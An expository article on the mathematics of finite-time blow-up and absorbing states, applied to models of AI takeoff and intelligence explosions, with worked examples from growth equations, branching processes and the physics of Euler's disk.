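# Finite-time singularity and absorbing-state models of technological takeoff

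## Growth laws, feedback loops and takeoff

A mathematical model has a finite-time singularity, or blow-up, if the quantity it describes grows past every finite level as time approaches a definite date, written t*. An absorbing state is one that a random process never leaves once it enters. Researchers have applied both ideas to the growth of population, technology and artificial intelligence (AI). Blow-up models bear on how fast AI could go from human ability to something far greater, and absorbing states bear on whether anyone could undo the result. The modelling goes back at least to 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population with a curve that ran to infinity in 2026. It has revived now that AI companies use AI systems in their own research.

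### Growth rates and doubling times

The growth rate of a quantity is its increase over a period divided by its size at the start. A town of 1,000 people that gains 20 in a year grows at 2% a year. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. At a constant growth rate, it is roughly 70 divided by the yearly percentage, so the town doubles in about 35 years at 2% and in about 10 years at 7%.

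Linear growth adds a fixed amount each year. A fund that starts at £1,000 and gains £100 a year doubles in 10 years, doubles again after 20 more, and doubles a third time after another 40. Exponential growth adds a fixed proportion each year, so every doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, by a constant fraction.

Suppose a quantity takes 10 years to double, then 8, then 6.4, with each doubling taking 20% less time than the one before. Let S be the sum of this infinite series of doubling times. Multiplying every term by 0.8 gives the same series without its first term, so S − 0.8S = 10, and S = 50. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit within 50 years, and the quantity passes every finite level before year 50, which is t*.

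The table shows how many years it takes to reach a given multiple of the starting size under each law. The first doubling takes ten years in every case.

| Multiple of starting size | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic (each doubling 20% shorter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 30 | 20 | 18 |
| 8 | 70 | 30 | 24.4 |
| 32 | 310 | 50 | 33.6 |
| 1,024 | 10,230 | 100 | 44.6 |
| 1,048,576 | 10,485,750 | 200 | 49.4 |

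For the first 20 years or so, the exponential and hyperbolic columns are so close that it might be hard to tell them apart in noisy data. Later they diverge widely, and all the hyperbolic growth beyond a factor of about a thousand occurs in the last five and a half years.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) derives all three laws from one equation, dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), where A is the growing quantity, dA/dt is its speed of increase, c is a positive constant and ε (epsilon) is the growth exponent. When A doubles, the next doubling requires twice as large an increase, while the speed has risen by a factor of 2^(1+ε). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the last. With ε = −1 that factor is 2, and growth is linear. With ε = 0 it is 1, and growth is exponential. With any positive ε, doubling times shrink by a constant fraction, so A becomes infinite in a finite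 time. In the worked example ε is about 0.32, so the speed rises about two and a half times whenever A doubles.

However, shrinking doubling times do not guarantee a blow-up. If the first doubling takes 10 years, the next 10/2, the next 10/3 and so on, the total time has no upper limit, passing 50 years at the 83rd doubling and 100 years much later. This growth is superexponential, meaning that it eventually overtakes every exponential, but it never becomes infinite in finite time. It is also faster at first than the hyperbolic example, completing ten doublings in 29 years rather than 45, so an observer who saw only those doublings would pick the wrong process as the explosive one.

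### The feedback loop and Good's argument

In the equation above, the speed of growth depends on how much has already accumulated. The AI models assume that a more capable system does better research, including research into AI, and so improves its successor faster. Population models have a similar feedback loop, in which more people have more ideas and better technology supports more people.

The classic statement is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defined as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design machines better than itself, and an "intelligence explosion"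 would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

Good's premises imply a feedback loop but do not specify a growth law. For example, a first machine with a capability of 100 might design one of 150, which designs one of 175, then 187.5, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, but capability never reaches 200. Predicting an explosion also requires an assumption about returns, meaning how much a given gain in capability speeds up the next. Even ordinary exponential growth comes from feedback (more rabbits have more young), so the fact that AI helps to build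 AI is not enough to establish an explosion. A blow-up in the equation above requires that doubling A more than doubles the speed of progress. Recent models of AI research express this requirement as a number, the returns ratio, which researchers try to estimate.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out a timetable for this feedback loop. In Ord's account of this toy model, computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research. Then AI researchers running on the same computers take over. Each time the hardware doubles in speed, so do they, so the next doubling takes one year, then half a year, then a quarter. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years. The calculation is the same as in the 50-year example, except that each interval is 50% shorter than the last instead of 20%. The result depends on every doubling needing the same amount of research and on nothing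 but the researchers' speed limiting progress. Ord disputes both assumptions, since progress in chips has needed growing amounts of labour and capital, and a new generation of chips cannot be manufactured in an arbitrarily short time.

### Takeoff and intelligence explosion

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), places the start of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at about median human performance on a very broad set of cognitive tasks. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that outperforms groups of thousands of human experts working together for years. With these as the end points, a takeoff could last weeks or decades.

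An intelligence explosion, in which AI capability grows rapidly because AI systems improve their successors, is one possible cause of a fast takeoff. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation GovAI, defines the term as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. It attributes the acceleration mostly to a larger research workforce. A few thousand people work on frontier AI research today, but a company can run many copies of an AI system in parallel, so automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers, and better successors would enlarge that workforce again. A fast exponential would meet this definition without a finite-time singularity, since ten years of progress in six months is a finite, twentyfold acceleration.

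A fast takeoff does not require a feedback loop, although the two terms are often used together. Human researchers could cause one by finding a much better method. A feedback loop could also begin so gradually that its first years resemble ordinary progress.

Observers disagree over whether Good's loop has begun. GovAI cites Anthropic's figure that, as of August 2026, AI systems did 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level human supervision. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes two views of such work. Some observers see the early stages of the loop, while others see AI tools in human-directed workflows as more mundane, comparable to a modern programming language or a digital spreadsheet. They disagree over whether the gains compound. The spreadsheet made accountants faster but did not produce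 better spreadsheets. Even a high share of work done by AI is weak evidence of compounding unless the resulting systems also shorten the next round of research. In the business press, Olson's *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (2026) reported a warning from prominent AI researchers that the world is not ready for a rapid intelligence explosion.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

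Arguments about these models often go wrong because the word "singularity" has three meanings. In mathematics it means the blow-up, a property of an equation and its solution. In much writing about AI it means an intelligence explosion, or the state of the world after one. It can also mean a horizon, a time beyond which people can no longer predict anything useful.

The horizon sense of "singularity" predates Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a conversation with John von Neumann. They discussed how ever faster technical progress seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity" in human history, after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tied the idea to minds greater than ours and called the singularity "a point where our models must be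 discarded and a new reality rules". He wrote that science-fiction writers faced an opaque wall across the future, because even their most careful extrapolations now ended in the unknowable. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

In an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (MIRI, 2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that writers were conflating distinct theses. He separated them into three schools: the "event horizon" school, advocated by Vinge; the "intelligence explosion" school, which he traced to Good; and the "accelerating change" school, associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The last holds that technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which can be used to predict when new inventions will arrive with fair precision. Yudkowsky argued that the strong versions of these theses contradict one another. A trend line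 can't be used to forecast the year 2099 if nobody can foresee what a superhuman mind will do, and the old trend will be wrong if such minds drive progress at machine speed.

None of those theses involves a vertical asymptote, the line at t* that a blow-up curve approaches and never crosses. Exponential curves do not have one. Kurzweil, the person the public most associates with the word "singularity", thought a mathematical singularity unlikely. Ord recounts that Kurzweil could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge, and preferred an equation whose solution grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. Genewein and colleagues list both the mathematical and the AI meaning in their glossary, and note that people commonly call the outcome of a rapid takeoff "the Singularity" even when the growth has no singularity. From here on, "singularity" has only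 its mathematical meaning, except in titles and quotations.

### How modellers read t*

Few modellers offer t*, the date at which the modelled quantity becomes infinite, as a forecast, though critics have often treated it as an absurd one. Ord writes that he is not sure whether anyone in the field believes the quantity will really reach infinity. Modellers typically expect the model to stop matching reality before t*, so on their reading t* is the date by which the model must have failed.

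People already treat exponential models this way without controversy. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially until food or space runs short, and then the growth curve flattens into an S. The exponential describes the early part well, and nobody discards it even though it would eventually predict a colony heavier than the Earth. Genewein and colleagues expect something similar of hyperbolic growth, since frictions in finite natural systems typically reduce growth rates long before the singularity. They add that nobody knows where those frictions set in for AI research.

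So a date for t* is less informative than it appears. In the 50-year example, if some limit halts growth at a thousand times the starting level, the model fails in year 45. If the limit is a million times the starting level, the model fails in the middle of year 50. A thousandfold difference in outcome therefore moves the date by less than five years. Ord makes a related point in defence of the models, that a hyperbola which fits for only a short time may still fit over a very large range of capability. To say something about the outcome of a takeoff, a modeller has to argue for a particular limit, because the growth equation does not include one.

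### Absorbing states

The standard example of an absorbing state is the gambler's ruin. A gambler with £3 plays an opponent with £7, and they bet £1 at a time on the toss of a fair coin. Play stops when the gambler's money reaches £0 or £10, so both of those are absorbing states. Because the coin is fair, the gambler's average holding stays at £3 throughout. If p is the chance of finishing with £10, then 10p = 3, so the gambler has a 30% chance of winning and a 70% chance of ruin.

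If the opponent has unlimited money, there is no upper absorbing state. In a fair game, the gambler is then certain to be ruined eventually, because play continues until the fortune reaches zero. If the gambler instead has a 60% chance of winning each toss and starts with £3, the chance of ruin is (2/3)³, or about 30%. In the other 70% of cases, the fortune grows without limit and never reaches zero. So a process may never reach an absorbing state, even over infinite time, if it tends to move away from that state fast enough.

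The definition of an absorbing state does not involve speed. A process can drift for a long time before it is absorbed, and it can grow explosively without having an absorbing state. Zero is absorbing for the gambler because the rules do not let him borrow. If he could, he might recover from ruin. Anyone who describes a real outcome as an absorbing state is likewise claiming that nothing will ever reverse it. This claim is easy to defend for the extinction of a species, because a population of zero has no births.

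## When a growth equation reaches infinity in finite time

For the power-law equation dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), the date of the blow-up depends on the growth exponent ε and the initial growth rate g. The growth rate is (dA/dt)/A = cA^ε, which rises with A whenever ε is positive. Its initial value is g = cA₀^ε, where A₀ is the starting value of A.

The algebra is easiest with A^(−ε), a quantity that shrinks towards zero as A grows. By the chain rule, its speed of change is −εA^(−ε−1) times dA/dt. Replacing dA/dt with cA^(1+ε) cancels every power of A and leaves −εc, which is constant. A^(−ε) therefore falls in a straight line from A₀^(−ε) and reaches zero after A₀^(−ε)/(εc) years, at which point A is infinite. Since g = cA₀^ε, that time is

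t* = 1/(εg),

and at any earlier time t, A = A₀(1 − t/t*)^(−1/ε).

The formula holds from any starting point, so the time left is always 1/(ε × the current growth rate). With ε = 1, a quantity growing at 10% a year has ten years left, and one growing at 100% a year has one year left. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses the same expression as an upper limit on the time left. If AI capability always grows at least as fast as the power law, it becomes infinite no later than t*.

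### How the date depends on the exponent

The table takes a quantity that starts out growing at 10% a year and varies only ε.

| ε | t* (years) | First doubling (years) | First doubling as a share of t* | Time to reach 1,024 times the start (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.0 | 50% | 10.0 |
| 0.39 | 26 | 6.1 | 24% | 23.9 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 6.7 | 6.7% | 50.0 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.7% | 67.0 |
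| 0 (exponential) | none | 6.9 | none | 69.3 |

Each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before, so the durations form a geometric series, and the first doubling takes up a fraction 1 − 2^(−ε) of the total time to infinity. That fraction is one half when ε is 1 and less than a hundredth when ε is 0.01.

Someone who has watched only one doubling therefore knows very little about t*. The first doubling is about eleven weeks shorter with ε = 0.1 than with ε = 0.01, but the blow-up comes 900 years earlier. Even after ten doublings, growth with ε = 0.01 is only about two years ahead of an exponential.

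In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, David Roodman, who has fitted such equations to world output, argued that the important question is whether ε exceeds 0, since any positive ε is enough for a singularity. He read the essay as focusing on whether ε equals 1. His own estimate of ε for gross world product since 10,000 BCE was about 0.55. He is right that any positive ε produces a singularity, but the date depends on the size of ε as well as its sign, since halving ε doubles t*.

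### The blow-up condition

Real growth need not follow a power law. Suppose instead that dA/dt = f(A), where f is any positive function. If A increases by a small amount dA while its speed is f(A), the gain takes a time of dA/f(A), just as a short stretch of road takes its length divided by the car's speed. Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞.

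If the integral is finite, A reaches infinity at that time. If it is infinite, A may still grow without limit, but it stays finite at every date. Mathematicians call this blow-up condition Osgood's criterion, after W. F. Osgood, who proved it in 1898. *An Osgood's criterion for a semilinear stochastic differential equation* (2014) starts from his proof and extends the criterion to equations with a random term. In the modern form in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (2026), f must have no jumps and must be positive at every level from A₀ upwards. If f fell to zero at some level, growth would stop there.

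Adding up doubling times gives a rough version of the condition. Growing from A to 2A at a rate of around f(A) takes about A/f(A). The quantity can reach infinity in finite time only if these times have a finite sum over infinitely many doublings. For exponential growth, A/f(A) is constant, so the sum is infinite.

*Numerical integration of blow-up problems on the basis of non-local transformations* (2017) gives two quicker tests. Blow-up requires f(A)/A to grow without limit, at least if f does not have erratic dips. Blow-up is certain if f(A) eventually grows at least as fast as A raised to some fixed power greater than 1, even A^1.001. If f(A) grows faster than A but slower than every higher power of A, it passes the first test and fails the second, so the integral is needed to determine whether blow-up occurs.

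### Growth between exponential and singular

The simplest example is f(A) = A log A, where log is the natural logarithm. The substitution x = log A makes the equation easier to solve, because dx/dt is the growth rate of A, f(A)/A. Here dx/dt = x, so log A grows exponentially and A grows as the exponential of an exponential. This double-exponential growth overtakes every exponential but has no singularity. If f(A) is instead A(log A)², then dx/dt = x², which is the power law with ε = 1, so both log A and A become infinite at a finite time t*.

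For example, suppose A starts at 10^3 and reaches 10^6 after ten years. Under A log A, the exponent doubles every ten years, so A reaches 10^12 in year 20 and 10^24 in year 30. Under A(log A)², each doubling of the exponent takes half as long as the one before, so A reaches 10^12 in year 15, 10^24 in year 17.5, and infinity in year 20.

Adding up the doubling times of A gives the same result. Under A log A, the nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n, as in the earlier example of doublings that take 10, 10/2, 10/3, … years, so the total time is infinite. Under A(log A)², the time is roughly proportional to 1/n², and the total is finite because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to about 1.64.

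An appendix to Ord's paper classifies many such functions. These are some of them, with constants left out.

| f(A) | Shape of A over time | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| √A | t² | No |
| A | e^t | No |
| A log A | e^(e^t) | No |
| A log A log(log A) | e^(e^(e^t)) | No |
| A(log A)² | e^(1/(t*−t)) | Yes |
| A² | 1/(t*−t) | Yes |
| A³ | 1/√(t*−t) | Yes |
| e^A | −log(t*−t) | Yes |

Multiplying A log A by log(log A), then by log(log(log A)), and so on makes growth faster each time, but A never reaches infinity in finite time. Raising the last factor in any of these products to any power above 1 produces a finite-time singularity.

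Singular growth is also not always hyperbolic. Near t*, the solution to dA/dt = A(log A)² is higher than any hyperbola with the same t*, because it reaches large values earlier. The solution to dA/dt = e^A is lower than any such hyperbola, and more of its growth comes in the last moments. With time in years, this second solution is 0 one year before t*, about 6 one day before, and only about 17 one second before.

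Ray Kurzweil preferred the equation A log A to a singular one. Ord reports that Kurzweil proposed it in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Kurzweil thought long-run data already showed double-exponential growth. He also gave a mechanism, which Ord arrived at independently. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of A, perhaps because researchers benefit a little from one another's work. Their combined contribution is then proportional to A log A.

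The mechanism gives a better argument than the wish to avoid infinity, because a finite world can't sustain a double exponential for long either. In the example above, A passes 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, after about 47 years. We should expect some limit in a finite world, whatever law growth follows below that limit.

How likely growth is to fall between exponential and singular depends on our assumptions. Economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" case of the power law because it requires ε to be exactly 0. By that standard, A log A is even more special. However, Ord points out that this reasoning assumes a power law. If the form of f is unknown, A log A should be given some probability. He still considers the range narrow in equations of this kind, since diminishing returns of almost any sort would push growth out of it. For example, a research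 process whose speed is proportional to A^0.95 log A eventually produces slower than exponential growth. The range becomes much wider if each round of improvement takes some minimum time.

### Why finite data cannot settle the question

If f is positive, growth from today's level to any higher finite level takes a finite time. Whether t* exists therefore depends on how f behaves at levels higher than any researchers have measured.

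A small term can determine whether a growth equation has a singularity. In dA/dt = A² − A³/K, with K equal to a million, the second term is only 1% of the first when A is 10,000, and noisy data would fit A² very well. A² alone has a singularity, but the full equation levels off at a million. A commentator in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* made the general point that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". It is just as easy to miss a singularity. Under dA/dt = A + A²/K, growth looks exponential until A approaches a million, and then A reaches infinity in finite time.

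A fit to data over a wide range can also predict a singularity that doesn't exist. Suppose A grows at a speed proportional to A log A, and researchers measure that speed at every level from a thousand to a million. A power law with ε = 0.10 matches the speed at both ends and differs from it by no more than about 6% in between. If A is growing at 10% a year when it reaches a million, the fitted power law puts t* 100 years later. Under the true law, A is about two trillion on that date, and there is no t*.

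A rising growth rate does not imply a singularity either. Ord gives the example of an AI measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continues, the logarithm of the measure grows as the square of time. This growth is superexponential but has no singularity, and in the long run it is slower than A log A.

Ord concludes that nobody can confirm or rule out a blow-up from measurements over a finite range without strong assumptions about the formula for f. The usual measurement is an elasticity, the percentage by which the speed of progress rises when A rises by 1%. In the power law it is 1 + ε. Ord considers an elasticity above 1 over some range to be limited evidence for a blow-up, and he recommends also looking at how the elasticity changes as A rises. If f is A log A, for example, the elasticity falls from about 1.14 when A is a thousand to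 1.07 when A is a million, and continues towards 1.

Jafari and colleagues are more confident in this kind of measurement. They propose that operators of AI systems estimate the elasticity from records of power use, bandwidth and benchmark scores, and they regard the estimate as a falsifiable test of runaway growth. But their proof that an elasticity above 1 leads to a blow-up assumes that the power-law bound holds at every level of capability, and records cover only the levels that systems have already reached. Their second approach is stronger because it gives a reason for how f behaves beyond the data. They translate limits on energy, memory and communication into ceilings on f, and look for ceilings low enough to make the integral infinite. If the physical premises are right, such an argument can rule out a blow-up.

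Whether a growth equation reaches infinity in finite time may not matter much to someone planning over a limited range of sizes. Two equations that give nearly the same growth rates between a thousand and a million also give nearly the same time for that thousandfold increase, however they behave above a million.

### How physicists treat singularities

Physicists often find singularities in equations that work well. *Singularities in Soft Matter Systems* (Sanjay, 2026) uses the term for a theory's ideal prediction at the point where the theory runs out of scale, not for a literal infinity in nature. Physicists can look near the singularity for an effect that their equations left out.

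A coin spinning to rest on a table is a familiar case. Euler's disk, a toy with a heavy steel disk and a smooth base, prolongs the motion to a minute or more. As the disk loses energy, it sinks closer to the surface, and its point of contact circles faster and faster. When the angle between the disk and the surface is small, the square of the circling frequency is inversely proportional to that angle. If the disk followed this rule until it lay flat, the frequency would become infinite.

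In 2000, the Cambridge mathematician Keith Moffatt attributed the disk's loss of energy to the viscosity of the thin layer of air under it, and calculated that the frequency would become infinite after about 100 seconds. According to Physics World's *The physics of a spinning coin*, this agreed with the toy's actual spinning time to within about 20%. Moffatt also found that his theory fails at around 100 turns a second, when the disk would have to accelerate downwards faster than gravity can pull it. *Imperfections, impacts, and the singularity of Euler's disk* (Baranyai and Várkonyi, 2017) reports that at such speeds even a speck of dust can make the disk lift off and strike the surface again.

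Physicists then argued for two decades about what drains the disk's energy. Rival theories of friction and air drag give different power laws, equivalent to values of ε between 3 and 6 for the frequency, and some of them are almost impossible to tell apart by experiment. Baranyai and Várkonyi note that under certain friction laws the energy approaches zero only gradually, with no finite-time singularity. As with the growth models, a good fit to the observed motion was not enough to identify the law behind it.

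Thorne, Zareei and colleagues made progress in *Air Drag Controls the Finite-Time Singularity of Euler's Disk* (2026) by varying the mass and size of the disk as well as fitting curves. They filmed the last ten seconds of motion at 1,000 frames a second. Standard theories of rolling friction predict that mass makes no difference, because both the friction and the disk's energy are proportional to it. Air drag depends on the disk's size, so a heavier disk should lose a smaller share of its energy to drag. Near the end, the motion depended on mass as a refined air-drag theory predicts. Lowering the air pressure to a tenth of an atmosphere reduced the losses, and a steel ring, which has no centre to trap air beneath it, never entered the air-drag phase. Rolling friction dominated earlier in the motion. The effective ε for the frequency therefore rose from about 3 to about 4.5 as air drag took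 over, and an extrapolation from the early phase alone would have used the wrong law.

The fitted singularity fell about three milliseconds before the last visible motion, a gap that Thorne and colleagues attribute to the disk losing contact with the surface. The fitted time was therefore accurate to within a few milliseconds, although the frequency never went far above 100 turns a second. Under the air-drag law, the time remaining must shrink by a factor of about 23 for the frequency to double, so a failure just before t* still leaves the frequency modest.

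What happens after the model fails varies from case to case. When a drop falls from a tap, surface tension squeezes the neck of liquid above it, and the standard equations predict that the neck's radius reaches zero and its curvature becomes infinite at a definite time. Eggers, in *Hydrodynamic Singularities*, says that attractive forces between molecules become important when the neck is 10 to 100 nanometres wide, and that random thermal motion can destabilise it even earlier. *Dynamics of nanojets* describes a simulated thread 6 nanometres wide, in which this thermal motion drives the break more effectively than surface tension. These details hardly affect the flow at larger scales, so once the neck has broken, physicists can use the same equations to calculate the motion of both pieces without knowing exactly how the break occurred.

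This is not always so. Eggers notes that when a drop spreads over a table, the equations imply an infinite loss of energy at its moving edge and falsely predict that the drop stops spreading. Only molecular-scale physics can correct this prediction. If the falling drop contains a little dissolved polymer, as Sanjay describes, the stretched molecules halt the collapse of the neck and leave a long-lived thread instead of a clean break. The equations for the pure liquid still predict a break at a definite time, so a physicist who did not know about the polymer would be wrong about both the time and the outcome.

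## Random growth and the absorbing state at infinity

The growth equations so far are deterministic, so each has either one blow-up date or none. Births and discoveries, however, arrive one at a time and at irregular intervals. The simplest model of growth by random steps is the pure birth process, which stays in each state n for a random time, then moves up to n + 1, and never goes down. The wait in state n has an exponential distribution with rate q_n, so it lasts 1/q_n on average. Exponential waits have no memory, so after an hour without a step, the expected further wait is still 1/q_n.

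Berestycki's Oxford lecture notes, *Applied Probability* (2020), describe a population whose members each give birth independently at rate λ. With n members, births occur at a total rate of nλ. The population stays finite at every date, and its average size grows as e^(λt). If each birth instead required two members to meet, the rate would be roughly proportional to n², and the population would go through infinitely many births in a finite time, which mathematicians call an explosion.

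### Why some birth processes explode

Let T be the sum of all the waits from the starting state upwards. If T is finite, the process explodes, and T is its explosion time.

The average of T is the sum of the average waits, 1/q₁ + 1/q₂ + 1/q₃ + … If T had any positive probability of being infinite, its average would be infinite. So if the sum is finite, T is finite with probability 1, and explosion is certain.

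If the sum is infinite, the process explodes with probability zero. The infinite sum alone does not prove this, because a random quantity can have an infinite average and still be finite every time. Berestycki's proof therefore uses e^(−T), which is positive if T is finite and zero if T is infinite. For a single wait with rate q, the average of e^(−wait) is 1/(1 + 1/q). The waits are independent, so the average of e^(−T) is 1 divided by the product (1 + 1/q₁)(1 + 1/q₂)(1 + 1/q₃)… Expanding the product gives 1 + 1/q₁ + 1/q₂ + … plus other positive terms, so the product is infinite whenever the sum is. The average of e^(−T) is then zero. Since e^(−T) is never negative, it is zero with probability 1, which means T is infinite with probability 1.

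The probability of explosion is therefore always 0 or 1. With rates of 1, 2, 3, … births a month, the average waits add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite, so there is no explosion. With rates of 1, 4, 9, …, the average waits add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64 months, so explosion is certain and takes that long on average. The same two series separated the growth rates A log A and A(log A)² in the smooth equations.

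### The state after an explosion

The waits define the process only up to T. By then it has passed every finite state, and the rates are defined only for finite states, so the modeller has to decide what happens next. The usual choice is to add a state, infinity, in which the process stays for ever. Berestycki calls the result the minimal process, because it is active for the shortest possible time. One alternative is to restart the process from a finite state, after which it may explode again. Both versions can satisfy the Markov property, which means that the future depends on the past only through the present state. They are also identical before T, so no one could tell them apart by observing the process before it explodes.

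Infinity is an absorbing state by convention, whereas zero is absorbing because an extinct population has no births. *Continuous state branching processes in random environment* (2015) models populations whose growth rate changes at random with outside conditions, and its definition of the process directly implies that a population that reaches zero stays there whatever the conditions. An argument that a real takeoff would be irreversible would need a mechanism that prevents a return, because the convention at infinity does not provide one.

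Berestycki also warns students not to rule out an explosion because it would be ridiculous in the application. They have to check whether the model's assumptions allow an explosion, and if so, the model is a poor one for that application. Takeoff modellers are usually more lenient towards such models because they expect them to fail before t*.

### Extinction or explosion

A branching process has deaths as well as births, so it can end at zero. Suppose a population starts with three members, and each event is a birth with probability 60% and a death with probability 40%. These are the odds of the gambler with £3 and a favourable coin, so the population has a roughly 30% chance of dying out. The rate of events doesn't affect this chance, because it changes only the timing of the steps. If events arrive at rate n, where n is the current population, the surviving 70% of populations grow without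 limit but never reach infinity. If events arrive at rate n², the survivors explode, reaching infinity in finite time. The second process therefore has two absorbing states, zero and infinity, and chance determines which one a population enters.

In *A continuous-state polynomial branching process*, Pei-Sen Li (2016) proved a general version for populations measured on a continuous scale, where a population of size x changes at a rate proportional to x^θ. The population ends at zero with probability e^(−kx), where k depends on the balance of births and deaths but not on θ, and otherwise grows without limit. If θ is greater than 1 and births outweigh deaths on average, it can reach infinite size in finite time.

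When θ is 1, members reproduce independently, and an explosion is possible only if the average jump size is infinite. *Coalescences in Continuous-State Branching Processes* (2018) credits the exact condition to Grey (1974). Like the blow-up condition, it requires the integral of a reciprocal to be finite.

The exponent θ also affects whether a population can reach zero. When θ is 2 or more, a population measured on a continuous scale can shrink towards zero but never reach it, because its changes become too slow as it shrinks. *On the explosion of a class of continuous-state nonlinear branching processes* (2019) therefore distinguishes four outcomes: a population can reach zero in finite time, shrink towards zero for ever, reach infinity in finite time, or tend towards infinity for ever.

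### When a diffusion can reach a boundary

A diffusion, such as David Roodman's model of world output, moves continuously under a steady push called drift and random jitter. It can reach a boundary such as zero or infinity if it has some chance of heading there without always turning back, and if it then arrives in finite time. William Feller's test for explosions checks both conditions in one calculation.

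Karatzas and Ruf (2013) recall in *Distribution of the time to explosion for one-dimensional diffusions* that a diffusion with no drift that can move anywhere on the number line never reaches infinity in finite time, however strong its random fluctuations. Such a process follows the path of a Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of an ordinary random walk, at a varying speed. The path keeps returning to its starting point, and the time spent on these returns adds up to infinity.

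Whether a population can reach zero depends on how its random fluctuations shrink as it gets smaller. If members have independent luck, the fluctuations in a population of size x are proportional to √x, which is large relative to x when x is small, so the population can reach zero. If all members share the same luck, the fluctuations are proportional to x. A bad year might then remove 10% of the population, but 90% remains each time, so no finite number of such years can reduce it to zero. These cases correspond to θ = 1 and θ = 2 in Pei-Sen Li's model.

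Mathematicians distinguish four kinds of boundary, which *Local explosions and extinction in continuous-state branching processes with logistic competition* (2021) defines as follows.

| Boundary | Can the process reach it? | Can the process leave it? |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | No | No |
| Entrance | No | Yes, if it starts there |
| Exit | Yes | No |
| Regular | Yes | Yes, unless the modeller stops it there |

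A regular boundary is absorbing only if the modeller chooses to make it absorbing. At an exit boundary, the diffusion cannot continue unless the modeller adds a jump back to a finite level, as in the restarted birth process.

Infinity can also be an entrance, as in one of Pei-Sen Li's examples, where deaths outweigh births and θ is between 1 and 2. A population that starts at infinity immediately falls to a finite size because large populations shrink so fast, and its expected time to reach zero is finite.

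### A distribution for the explosion date

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies this mathematics to AI research. In its model, A is software quality, the amount of capability a given amount of compute yields. Improvements arrive at random at a rate proportional to A^ε, and each multiplies A by a factor greater than 1. Li and colleagues call this a Good process, after I. J. Good. When improvements are tiny and frequent, A closely follows dA/dt = cA^(1+ε).

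If AI does all the research, ε equals λ − β, where λ measures how research output scales with research labour and β measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. The returns ratio r is λ/β, so ε is positive exactly when r exceeds 1.

If every improvement doubles A, each average wait is 2^(−ε) times the previous one, like the doubling times in the deterministic equation, so the sum of the average waits is finite only if ε is positive. The rule for birth processes then implies that explosion is certain when r is above 1 and impossible otherwise. Li and colleagues prove the same result for improvements of random size, provided that the sizes are positive and drawn independently from one distribution. Even occasional enormous breakthroughs do not cause an explosion when ε is zero, because improvements keep arriving at the same average rate and infinitely many of them would take infinite time.

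The threshold is therefore the same as in the equation without chance, but this depends on there being no setbacks. In the example with a population of three, 30% of populations died out even though births outnumbered deaths on average.

Li and colleagues illustrate the timing with ε = 0.39, GovAI's central estimate, and improvements that each double A. The average wait for the first improvement is 4.5 months, and each later wait averages 2^(−0.39), or about 0.76, times the one before. These averages (4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 and so on) add up to 19 months. Smooth growth with a first doubling of 4.5 months has the same t*, so in this case chance does not change the average date.

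The explosion date varies widely. The standard deviation of an exponential wait equals its mean, and the variances (squared standard deviations) of independent waits add up. The total variance is 4.5² + 3.4² + 2.6² + …, or about 48, so the explosion date has a standard deviation of about 7 months and a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of 0.37. The date has a 5% chance of falling before 9.7 months and a 5% chance of falling after 31.9 months. The first wait accounts for 42% of the variance and the first two for 66%, so an unusually late explosion usually results from a slow start.

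The spread depends heavily on the size of the improvements. In the table below, the size varies but the initial pace stays fixed at the equivalent of one doubling every 4.5 months.

| Effect of each improvement on A | Mean date (months) | Coefficient of variation | 5% to 95% range (months) | Chance of explosion within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1% | 16.7 | 0.04 | 15.5 to 17.9 | Almost zero |
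| Adds 10% | 17.0 | 0.14 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubles it | 19.0 | 0.37 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| Multiplies it by 10 | 25.2 | 0.65 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

Good and bad luck average out over many steps when each improvement is 1%. If improvements are tenfold, the date depends mostly on the first few waits, the first of which averages 15 months.

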